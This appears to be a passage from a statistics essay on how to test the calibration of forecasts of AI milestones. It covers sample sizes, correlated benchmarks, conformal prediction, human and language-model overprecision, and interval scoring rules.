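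*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]².

The 1.645 limits the chance of failing a calibrated forecaster to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching the miscalibrated one. The answer here is 33, and it rises quickly as the error gets smaller:

| True coverage of "90%" intervals | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 20 |
| 75% | 33 |
| 80% | 69 |
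| 85% | 253 |

With 33 forecasts, a forecaster fails the test by missing seven or more. A calibrated forecaster has about a 4% chance of failing, and a forecaster with 75% coverage has about a 75% chance. The second chance is slightly lower than the 80% we asked for because the formula uses a normal approximation.

Checking the coverage of narrower intervals takes more outcomes. It would take 90 resolved forecasts to distinguish 50% coverage from 37%, which is the difference between the two ways of combining the forecasts of LEAP's experts.

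Checking ten groups of forecasts separately takes ten times as many forecasts, or 330 for the original comparison. Even then, a forecaster who is calibrated in every group has a 40% chance of failing at least one of the ten tests. Reducing that chance to below 5% requires a stricter test in each group, which raises the total to about 580 forecasts.

### Outcomes with a common cause

Scores on different benchmarks depend on the same supply of computing power, the same training methods and the same few laboratories. So in a year when forecasters are surprised by the scores on one benchmark, they are often surprised by the scores on others.

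Call it a hit when an interval contains the outcome. If every forecast has a probability *p* of a hit and every pair of hits has correlation *r*, the variance of the share of hits among *n* forecasts is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

Independent forecasts would have only the first factor. We therefore learn about as much from *n* correlated forecasts as from *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, which we can call the effective number:

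| Correlation between hits | 20 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, so it can reach 33 only if the correlation is below about 0.03, no matter how many benchmarks we add. With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, the coverage of a calibrated panel's 90% intervals has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 if the outcomes were independent, so observed coverage of 75% would be unremarkable.

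The value 0.3 is an illustration, and the right value depends on what we count. If forecast errors follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.45, the correlation between one outcome falling above its forecast median and another doing the same is 0.3. For hits on 90% intervals, the correlation is only about 0.13, so 20 forecasts are equivalent to about six independent ones. Correlations can also be negative, for example if laboratories focus on one benchmark and neglect another, and the effective number of forecasts is then larger than *n*.

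Misses in the same direction at the same date are especially easy to overcount. Suppose five benchmark scores all finish the year above their 90% quantiles. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of this. But suppose a powerful new training method arrives in one year out of ten and lifts all five scores above those quantiles, while in other years none of them gets that high. Each quantile is then correct, but the chance of all five misses is 10%. In that case, the five misses together provide no more evidence about the forecaster's calibration than any one of them would alone.

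The three XPT benchmarks are a milder case. If the three scores had always moved together, the chance of the superforecasters' PIT values all being so high would have been 20%, not 0.8%.

### More people or more years

Adding forecasters doesn't make up for having few milestones. If everyone gives the same interval on a question, their hits have a correlation of 1 and the effective number of observations is 1, whatever the panel's size. If their intervals differ, the share that contains the outcome still depends mostly on that one outcome. A larger panel does give a more precise estimate of the median forecast, and it lets us compare forecasters.

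More rounds of forecasting help. If a panel makes a new set of forecasts each year, after the previous set has resolved, and its probabilities are correct given everything that has happened, the hits in one year are uncorrelated with those in earlier years. Twenty benchmarks a year with a correlation of 0.3 carry about as much information as three independent forecasts, so collecting the equivalent of 33 independent forecasts takes 11 years. With a thousand benchmarks a year, it would still take ten years.

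Forecasts for several years made in one sitting don't count as separate rounds, because one unexpected breakthrough could make all of them too low.

### Distributions issued only once

These numbers are for a single level of coverage over all forecasts. Testing distribution calibration requires a group of outcomes for each distribution, and most elicited distributions have only one, so the evaluator has to pool similar forecasts, perhaps by width, horizon and shape. Dividing each of these into three categories gives 27 groups, and 33 independent forecasts per group would total 891. These would still test only the 90% intervals, and opposite errors within a group could cancel, as they did for the two invented benchmarks. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, because with enough possible groupings, any forecaster will look miscalibrated in some of them by chance.

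Dividing the outcome scale into more periods makes the problem much worse. The earlier count of 1,001 distributions was for five periods and steps of 10%. Ten periods call for smaller steps, because the average period gets half as much probability. Steps of 5% give about 10 million distributions. Twenty periods in steps of 2.5% give more than a quadrillion. Marx and Kuleshov note that the number of distributions in a fine grid grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

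A forecaster who can choose which distributions to issue, and who learns each outcome before the next forecast, can reach local calibration against any sequence of outcomes, given enough rounds. According to *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025), older methods needed a number of rounds that grew exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, *d*. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) proves that for any fixed average error ε, a number that grows only as a power of *d* is enough. The exponent is proportional to 1/ε², so with ten possible outcomes and an average error of 0.1, even a constant of proportionality of 1 would give 10¹⁰⁰ rounds. The paper also proves that very high accuracy needs more rounds than any fixed power of *d*. These methods don't help evaluators, who have to judge distributions the panel has already issued.

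### What past errors can guarantee

A forecast's user may care more about whether it is reliable for this kind of question than about how often similar forecasts came true. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Barber and colleagues ask whether past data can guarantee coverage for every patient without any assumption about how outcomes depend on age or other features.

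A simple method called split conformal prediction guarantees average coverage. Suppose we have 39 past errors, each the distance between a forecast and its outcome. We assume that the past errors and the next one are **exchangeable**, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 40 places when we sort all the errors by size. It has a 36/40 = 90% chance of being no larger than the 36th smallest past error, so an interval that extends that far on each side of the new forecast has 90% coverage.

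This 90% is an average over all the sets of 39 errors we might have had. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a formula for how far below that average the coverage from a particular set can fall when the errors are independent. With 39 errors, we can be 95% confident that the true coverage is at least about 81%.

Building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, Vovk also proves that no useful method can meet the stronger guarantee. Such a method would need 90% coverage at every exact amount of computing power used in training, whatever the relationship between computing power and scores. Suppose it gives a short interval at some amount. A second world could differ from the first only in a tiny range around that amount, where outcomes are scattered over an enormous distance. The past record almost certainly contains no case from that range, so the method gives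 the same short interval in both worlds, and in the second world the interval usually misses. To have 90% coverage in every possible world, the method must give infinitely long intervals at least 90% of the time. If the outcome has a fixed list of possible values, the prediction must include at least 90% of them on average.

Barber and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee hardly helps. It requires coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. One crude solution is to use intervals with average coverage of 1 − αδ. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the questions, that means 99% intervals. They prove that no method can do essentially better, judged by average interval length. Split conformal prediction needs at least 99 past errors to give a finite 99% interval, compared with nine for a 90% interval.

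There are several ways around these results. Vovk points out that the proof fails for features that recur. If each benchmark is labeled "new" or "mature", we can use only the past errors with the same label, which gives a valid and possibly narrow interval once there are enough of them. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more general condition, in which we multiply the coverage errors by a chosen function of the features and require the average to be zero. If the function is 1 for new benchmarks and 0 for the rest, the condition requires correct coverage on new benchmarks. We can also assume that outcomes change smoothly with the features. The theorems rule out only a guarantee from data alone, so an expert could still be calibrated on every kind of question.

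These results don't apply to distribution calibration, because it conditions on the forecast instead of the features. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* gives a method that sorts past cases into groups and uses each group's past outcomes as the forecast for new members. The method produces a band rather than a single curve, and the band is guaranteed to contain a locally calibrated curve, assuming exchangeability. In a group with *m* past outcomes, the band is 1/(*m* + 1) thick, since the new outcome could move the cumulative curve by that much.

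| How we group 40 past outcomes | Thickness of the band |
|---|---|
| One group of 40 | 2.4 percentage points |
| Ten groups of 4 | 20 percentage points |
| None in the new forecast's group | 100 percentage points |

Every possible distribution falls within the band in the last row. An AI forecast that nobody has issued before is usually in this position unless we pool it with others.

### When the pace of progress changes

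Exchangeability also justifies using a recalibration map on new questions. Errors can be correlated and still exchangeable, as long as any common cause affects past and future questions alike. A common cause that first appears after the last resolved forecast breaks exchangeability.

Suppose that yearly gains on benchmarks have followed a bell curve with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5, and that a panel has forecast exactly this distribution. A recalibration map based on 40 past outcomes would leave the forecasts roughly as they are. Then a new training method doubles the average gain to 20 points, but the panel keeps making the same forecast. Only 24% of outcomes now fall below the forecast's 90% quantile of 16.4 points.

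Refitting the map helps slowly. After ten more outcomes, a map fitted to all 50 would move the 90% quantile to about 21 points, but only 56% of new outcomes would fall below that. We could instead fit the map to just the latest ten outcomes, but the 90% quantile would then depend on the single highest one.

If the panel had noticed the change and raised its forecasts by 10 points, the old correction would still have worked. A correction depends on a stable relationship between forecasts and outcomes. That relationship can stay the same when the pace of AI progress changes, if forecasters adjust to the new pace. It can also shift when the pace is steady, if forecasters react to their earlier mistakes.

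The record of AI forecasts is too short to show how stable the relationship between past and later errors is. For example, the errors Hypermind's forecasters made in 2022 were a good guide to their errors a year later on MMLU but not on MATH.

Even a long record doesn't guarantee that recalibration will help. Marx and Kuleshov applied the global recalibration map to four models' forecasts of wind power and sunspots, refitting it at every step to all the outcomes so far. Although each series ran for 1,000 steps, the map made calibration worse in five of the eight cases.

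We should test a recalibration map for AI forecasts by fitting it to earlier rounds and applying it to later ones. If we split the questions at random instead, a single surprise can affect both halves, and the map will seem to predict a surprise it was fitted to. A correction is most likely to carry over when the same panel answers the same kind of question at a similar horizon, and when the error has recurred in several rounds for different reasons, rather than on five benchmarks in one bad year.

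### Methods that adapt as outcomes arrive

Some methods drop the assumption that past and future errors are alike. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the intervals after every outcome. If α is the target miss rate and α*ₜ* is the rate used to build the interval at step *t*, the rule is

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*),

where err*ₜ* is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With a target of 10% and the step size they use in their experiments, γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α*ₜ* by 0.0045, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises it by 0.0005, which makes the next interval narrower. They tried this on the volatility of 12 stocks. The four they show are ones where a fixed 10% rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, and the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage throughout.

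The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. After *T* steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(*T*γ). Once α*ₜ* falls below zero, the interval includes everything and can't miss, so α*ₜ* goes back up. The reverse happens above one. Because α*ₜ* stays near the range from zero to one, the share of misses must approach α as *T* grows.

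The size of this bound matters for small records. The table compares it with a bound for split conformal prediction with independent errors from a single distribution, quoted in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026). All figures are in percentage points, for 90% intervals.

| Method | What the bound limits | 40 outcomes | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Average error in the next interval's coverage, if errors are alike | 10 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
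| Adaptive, γ = 0.005 | Error in coverage over all intervals so far, for any sequence | no limit | 45 | 4.5 |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.1 | The same | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

With the smaller step, the bound is uninformative until about 200 outcomes have arrived. The larger step makes the bound useful sooner, but it also makes the intervals erratic. One miss turns a 90% interval into a 99% interval, and a second miss in a row makes at least the next eight intervals infinite.

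Gui and colleagues explain why forcing observed coverage to stay close to its target can make the intervals worse. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's coverage varies by luck. Its standard deviation is about 5 percentage points after 40 independent outcomes and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of outcomes. A method that keeps coverage closer to the target than that has to widen or narrow its intervals in response to luck. They prove that requiring the error to shrink no faster than 1/√*T* does not make the intervals worse, apart from constant factors. Their method uses split conformal prediction and intervenes only when coverage would otherwise leave the permitted range.

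Other methods are designed to adjust faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods without requiring the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises how it calculates past errors, while keeping the long-run guarantee of Gibbs and Candès.

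Average coverage alone is a weak guarantee, since a trick like the one with the ten benchmarks would also achieve it. Marx and Kuleshov therefore also guarantee that the average score ends up nearly as good as that of the best forecaster supplied to the method. In the wind and sunspot tests, a practical approximation of their method improved calibration in all eight cases, by 13% to 92%. The guarantee doesn't cover the approximation, which raised the average percentage error by more than a tenth in two cases.

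The main obstacle to using any of these methods for AI milestones is that they could rarely update. Twenty benchmark questions that resolve on the same day allow only one adjustment before the next round of forecasts. At one round a year, the adaptive method with the smaller step would need about two centuries before its guarantee ruled anything out.

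## What each standard demands of forecasters

AI milestones resolve too slowly to allow much correction of forecasts after the fact, so forecasters have to do most of the calibration themselves. How much they have to do depends on the standard.

| | Global quantile calibration | Distribution calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | No bias on average, though opposite errors may cancel | No bias in any distribution the forecaster issues |
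| Width | Intervals wide enough on average | Wider intervals on the questions that produce larger errors |
| Shape and tails | Outcomes reach each tail as often as stated, over all forecasts | The same for each distribution |
| Record to keep | How many outcomes fell below each stated quantile | The same counts for each group of similar forecasts |
| What the forecaster has to know | The usual size and direction of their errors | Which questions deserve more confidence than others |

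If errors stay similar over time, a forecaster can meet the global standard by making the same correction to every new forecast. The local standard also requires knowing which forecasts to move or widen.

### An established benchmark and a new one

In an invented example, a forecaster answers equal numbers of questions about established and new benchmarks, and their best guesses are right on average for both. Their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points on established benchmarks and 10 points on new ones. This year their best guesses are 75 for an established benchmark and 40 for a new one.

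A forecaster can easily meet the global standard by pooling all past errors and putting the same spread around every best guess. The PIT values are then uniform, because the new errors come from the same pool that defines the forecasts. To meet the local standard, the forecaster has to separate the two kinds of error.

| Interval | Established benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, pooled errors | 71.6 to 78.4 (contains 74% of outcomes) | 36.6 to 43.4 (contains 26%) |
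| 90%, pooled errors | 62.2 to 87.8 (nearly 100%) | 27.2 to 52.8 (80%) |
| 50%, separate errors | 73.0 to 77.0 (50%) | 33.3 to 46.7 (50%) |
| 90%, separate errors | 70.1 to 79.9 (90%) | 23.6 to 56.4 (90%) |

When errors are pooled across all kinds of question, coverage is right overall but wrong for each kind. Separating the errors by kind corrects this and narrows the 90% intervals from an average of 26 points to 21.

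Both methods use a **reference class**, a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the new one. A broad class is enough for the global standard, but the local standard requires narrower classes, divided by whatever predicts the size of the errors, so each contains fewer cases.

A forecast can have the right width but the wrong shape. For example, the score on another new benchmark may depend on whether some laboratory finds a training method that suits it. The forecaster gives this a 30% chance and expects a score of about 65 if it happens (with a standard deviation of 8) and about 25 if it doesn't (with a standard deviation of 5). The combined distribution has a mean of 37 and a standard deviation of 19. A single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts 20% of the probability between 35 and 45, while the combined distribution puts only 2% there. Thinking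 through separate scenarios helps mainly with the local standard, because errors of shape on different questions can cancel in the global count.

For date questions, it is useful to check what the curve implies at several dates. A forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2045. With straight lines between these points, the chance that it happens in 2032, if it hasn't already, is 10/60, or about 17%. For 2033, the chance falls to about 6%. A forecaster who can think of no reason for the drop should change one of the three answers. This check can improve the probability at each date, which is what threshold calibration tests, but consistent answers can still all be too early or too late.

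### Experiments on people's intervals

Psychologists call it **overprecision** when people state distributions that are too narrow for what they know. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (2023) that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time.

One proposed remedy is to divide the full range of outcomes into bins and ask for the probability of each, with a total of 100%. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, had 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the high temperature one month ahead in three ways:

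| Method | 90% intervals containing the outcome | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a 90% interval | 74% | 24°F |
| Stating the 5% and 95% quantiles | 74% | 33°F |
| Giving probabilities for nine bins | 88% | 32°F |

In a second experiment, on the temperature in Washington, DC, the outcome fell inside 29% of the intervals that people stated directly and 74% of those calculated from bins.

The comparison between methods is fair because everyone forecast the same weather. But the actual temperatures were all between 67°F and 73°F in the first experiment and between 31°F and 40°F in the second, so each experiment tested coverage against close to a single outcome. The 88% is therefore weak evidence that bins make people calibrated. The range and number of bins also affected the width of the intervals, so the design of the form partly determines how uncertain the forecasters look.

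Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspect that people put some probability in every bin, even those they consider impossible, because the form suggests they should. They ran ten studies in which people predicted football scores or other participants' preferences. Some participants also gave probabilities for a full set of bins before everyone rated their confidence in the same way, for example by giving the chance that their prediction was within five points of the outcome. Filling in the bins usually raised confidence and sometimes had no effect, although Hu and Simmons had expected it to lower confidence. They also failed to replicate a finding by Haran and colleagues that people who practise with bins state wider intervals afterwards.

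Both sets of results can be right, because a form can widen the distribution a person records while making that person more certain. Evaluators score the recorded distribution, so bins may still be worth using in surveys. But the width a form adds will be much the same on every question. This helps with the average width that the global standard requires, but does little to show forecasters which questions need wider distributions.

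Soll and colleagues offer an explanation for the narrow distributions. They asked people about quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. A calibrated answer has to allow for both the differences between commuters and the forecaster's own ignorance of Philadelphia. People knew that they lacked knowledge, but their distributions were only roughly as spread out as the real differences, which left too little room for their ignorance.

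Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with a reference class of AI benchmarks. If past yearly gains had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the forecaster's uncertainty about this year's average gain also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the forecast should have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. A 90% interval based only on the past gains would contain about 76% of outcomes.

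### Professional economists

The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists to divide their probability among bins for US output growth and inflation, so it shows how well the remedy works for experts over many years. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compares the economists' squared errors from 1982 to 2022 with the variances of their distributions. The ratio should average one for calibrated forecasters, but it was between two and four at horizons of one to two years and below one at horizons of under a year, where the economists were too cautious. If the errors follow bell curves, 90% intervals contain 76% of outcomes at a ratio of two and 59% at a ratio of four. The estimated ratios are imprecise, and the inflation data are compatible with a ratio of one at every horizon.

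Del Negro's second analysis, *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), is closer to a test of the local standard. It checks whether economists make larger errors when they state more uncertainty. If they know when to be uncertain, a 50% increase in the stated standard deviation should go with a 50% increase in the typical error. At horizons of three quarters or less, the data are compatible with this. Beyond five quarters, stated uncertainty about output growth had no detectable relationship with the size of the errors. For inflation, the relationship at the longer horizons was only a fifth to a half as strong as it should have been.

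So an economist whose errors are twice as large as stated could correct for this on average by doubling the width of every distribution, but would still not know which forecasts most needed widening. I expect the same problem with AI milestones, where many forecasts look much further ahead than two years.

### Overprecision before the questions resolve

Sometimes we can see that a group's intervals are too narrow without waiting for any outcomes. In late 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) asked readers of Carlini's website about 30 questions, half of them yes/no and half asking for 90% intervals. One asked what share of the human participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. The follow-up, *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025), points out that whatever the answer is, at most half of the respondents' intervals can contain it.

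When forecasters' intervals don't all overlap, they can't all contain the true answer. If four people answer 10–30, 20–50, 60–80 and 70–90, no number lies in more than two of their intervals, so coverage on that question can't exceed 50%.

One such question doesn't prove miscalibration. If coverage on one of 15 interval questions can't exceed 50%, the group could still reach 90% overall by averaging 93% on the other 14. But if the highest possible coverage, averaged over all the questions, is below 90%, the group must be overprecise however AI develops. Carlini writes that the overconfidence is consistent across all the questions, though his "at most half" describes only one. Some respondents could still be calibrated, most likely those who gave very wide intervals.

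The same reasoning applies to LEAP, whose experts disagree with each other about as much as each is uncertain. Suppose that on every question they all give bell curves of the same width, and that the centres of these curves follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. An outcome exactly in the middle of the centres would then fall inside 90% of the experts' 90% intervals, and any other outcome would fall inside fewer. The experts could therefore be calibrated as a group only if every outcome landed exactly in the middle, which won't happen. Real forecasts are less regular, but that much disagreement is a strong sign that the typical expert's distribution is too narrow.

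### Language models as forecasters

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news about topics such as business, politics and sport. The models could search an archive of about 320,000 earlier articles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the worst, at 61.5%. If the 1,000 questions are independent, chance would typically move a calibrated model's coverage by only about one percentage point, so all 11 models were clearly overprecise.

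The models' coverage was worse on harder questions, falling from about 86% when a model finished after one round of searching to 65% when it took five. A model decides how long to search before it states an interval, so it had a sign that the question was hard but still didn't widen the interval enough. This failure is local, so widening every interval by the same factor could bring average coverage to 90% but would probably leave the easy questions above that and the hard ones below.

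Coverage also fell as the true answer grew, from above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10 to below 65% when it was over 100,000. I put less weight on this result because the questions are grouped by their outcomes. An unexpectedly large outcome can move a question into a higher group, which lowers that group's coverage even if the forecasts are well calibrated overall.

Overprecision depends partly on the prompt and on how much the model reasons. When the prompt didn't mention a confidence level, the coverage of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 75% to 68%. More reasoning raised the coverage of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%. The gap may have narrowed since this test, because developers have released stronger models, and newer models in the test mostly did better than older ones from the same company. By contrast, *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*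 (Schwarz, 2026) describes excessive caution in Claude Opus 4.6 and other forecasting systems.

### What to reward

A survey that paid people for coverage alone would get bad forecasts. If the target is 90%, a forecaster can give an interval from 0 to 100 on nine benchmark questions out of ten and a single point on the tenth. The nine intervals are certain to contain the outcome, and the point will almost certainly miss, so the forecaster will almost certainly get exactly 90% coverage.

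Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by using the interval score, a penalty that includes the width. For a 90% interval from *l* to *u* and an outcome *y*, it is

(*u* − *l*) + 20 × (the distance from *y* to the interval, or zero if *y* is inside).

Raising the upper end by one point always adds 1 to the penalty, but it also subtracts 20 if the outcome is well above the upper end. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of an outcome above the upper end is more than 1/20. The best upper end is therefore the forecaster's true 95% quantile, and by the same reasoning the best lower end is the 5% quantile.

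Here is the average penalty for three forecasters who answer the questions about established and new benchmarks. All three have the same coverage.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the two kinds of error separate | 90% | 27 |
| Pools the errors | 90% | 35 |
| Gives nine intervals from 0 to 100 and one single point | 90% | 100 |

Like every proper score, the score rewards both calibration and information. A forecaster who learns something that halves the errors on new benchmarks, and narrows the intervals to match, will get a lower penalty while coverage stays at 90%. A poor score doesn't by itself show poor calibration, so an organiser should pay forecasters by the score and publish coverage separately to diagnose calibration.

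The score also depends on the units. In this example, new benchmarks account for about three quarters of the first forecaster's penalty because the errors on them are larger. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of all the values before scoring, so that questions with answers in the millions don't outweigh questions with answers in percentages. They suggest using the resulting score to train forecasting models. However, it uses only the two ends of the interval, so log loss or CRPS is a better basis for paying forecasters when the whole distribution is needed.

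### One capability by 2028

Song and colleagues argue that distribution calibration allows "optimal decisions for each individual prediction", which global calibration can't guarantee. But Resin and colleagues say that for numerical outcomes, distribution calibration is "very difficult, if not impossible, to check". They recommend combining weaker checks chosen to suit the problem. I think both are right, but a planner with a single decision needs something weaker than distribution calibration and can check more than Resin and colleagues suggest.

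Suppose an official can spend $2 million on defences against an AI capability. Without them, the capability will do $10 million of damage if it arrives by the end of 2028. The defences would prevent all of that damage, so they are worth buying if the chance of arrival by then is above 20%. The official has a forecast of 30%.

An official acting on a 30% chance that a milestone will arrive by the cutoff needs about 30% of milestones given that chance to arrive in time. Global calibration gives little assurance of this. The forecaster's PIT values could be uniform over all milestones even if only 10% of those given a 30% chance arrived in time, provided that other errors offset the shortfall.

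However, the official's decision depends only on the yes/no forecast for the end of 2028, so it makes no difference whether the remaining 70% falls in 2030 or 2080. A single reliability diagram, drawn from past forecasts with similar horizons, is enough to check a yes/no forecast against even the strictest standard. If the defences took longer to build, or the damage depended on the year of arrival, the official would need a diagram for each date that mattered.

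Even if the diagram is perfect, the argument of Song and colleagues has a gap. Decisions based on a locally calibrated forecast are the best available to someone who knows only the forecast, but the official also knows what kind of capability is being forecast. Suppose that, among milestones with a forecast of 30%, half of the software ones arrive in time and only 10% of the robotics ones do. With equal numbers of each, the forecasts are calibrated, but the official should pay for defences against a software capability and not against a robotics one. The 2016 survey of AI researchers erred in roughly this way, with too little probability on writing and coding tasks and too much on games and physical tasks. So the official should also compare the forecaster's past errors by subject, and check that the probabilities for 2027, 2028 and 2030 are consistent with one another.

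Resin and colleagues suggest a similar combination for outcomes that fall into classes, which could be periods such as "by 2028", "2029 to 2035" and "later or never". An evaluator would check whether the period with the highest forecast probability is the most common outcome, whether it occurs as often as that probability indicates, and whether each period's average probability matches its overall frequency. They say nobody has yet tried this in practice.

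Too few forecasts have resolved for any of these checks to be conclusive, but the official only has to show that the chance is above 20%, not that it is exactly 30%. Telling 30% from 20% takes about 110 independent forecasts, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 30% from 10% takes about 25. If a cheaper first step cost $0.5 million and prevented half of the damage, it would be worth paying for at any probability above 10%, so the official could justify it with far fewer resolved forecasts.
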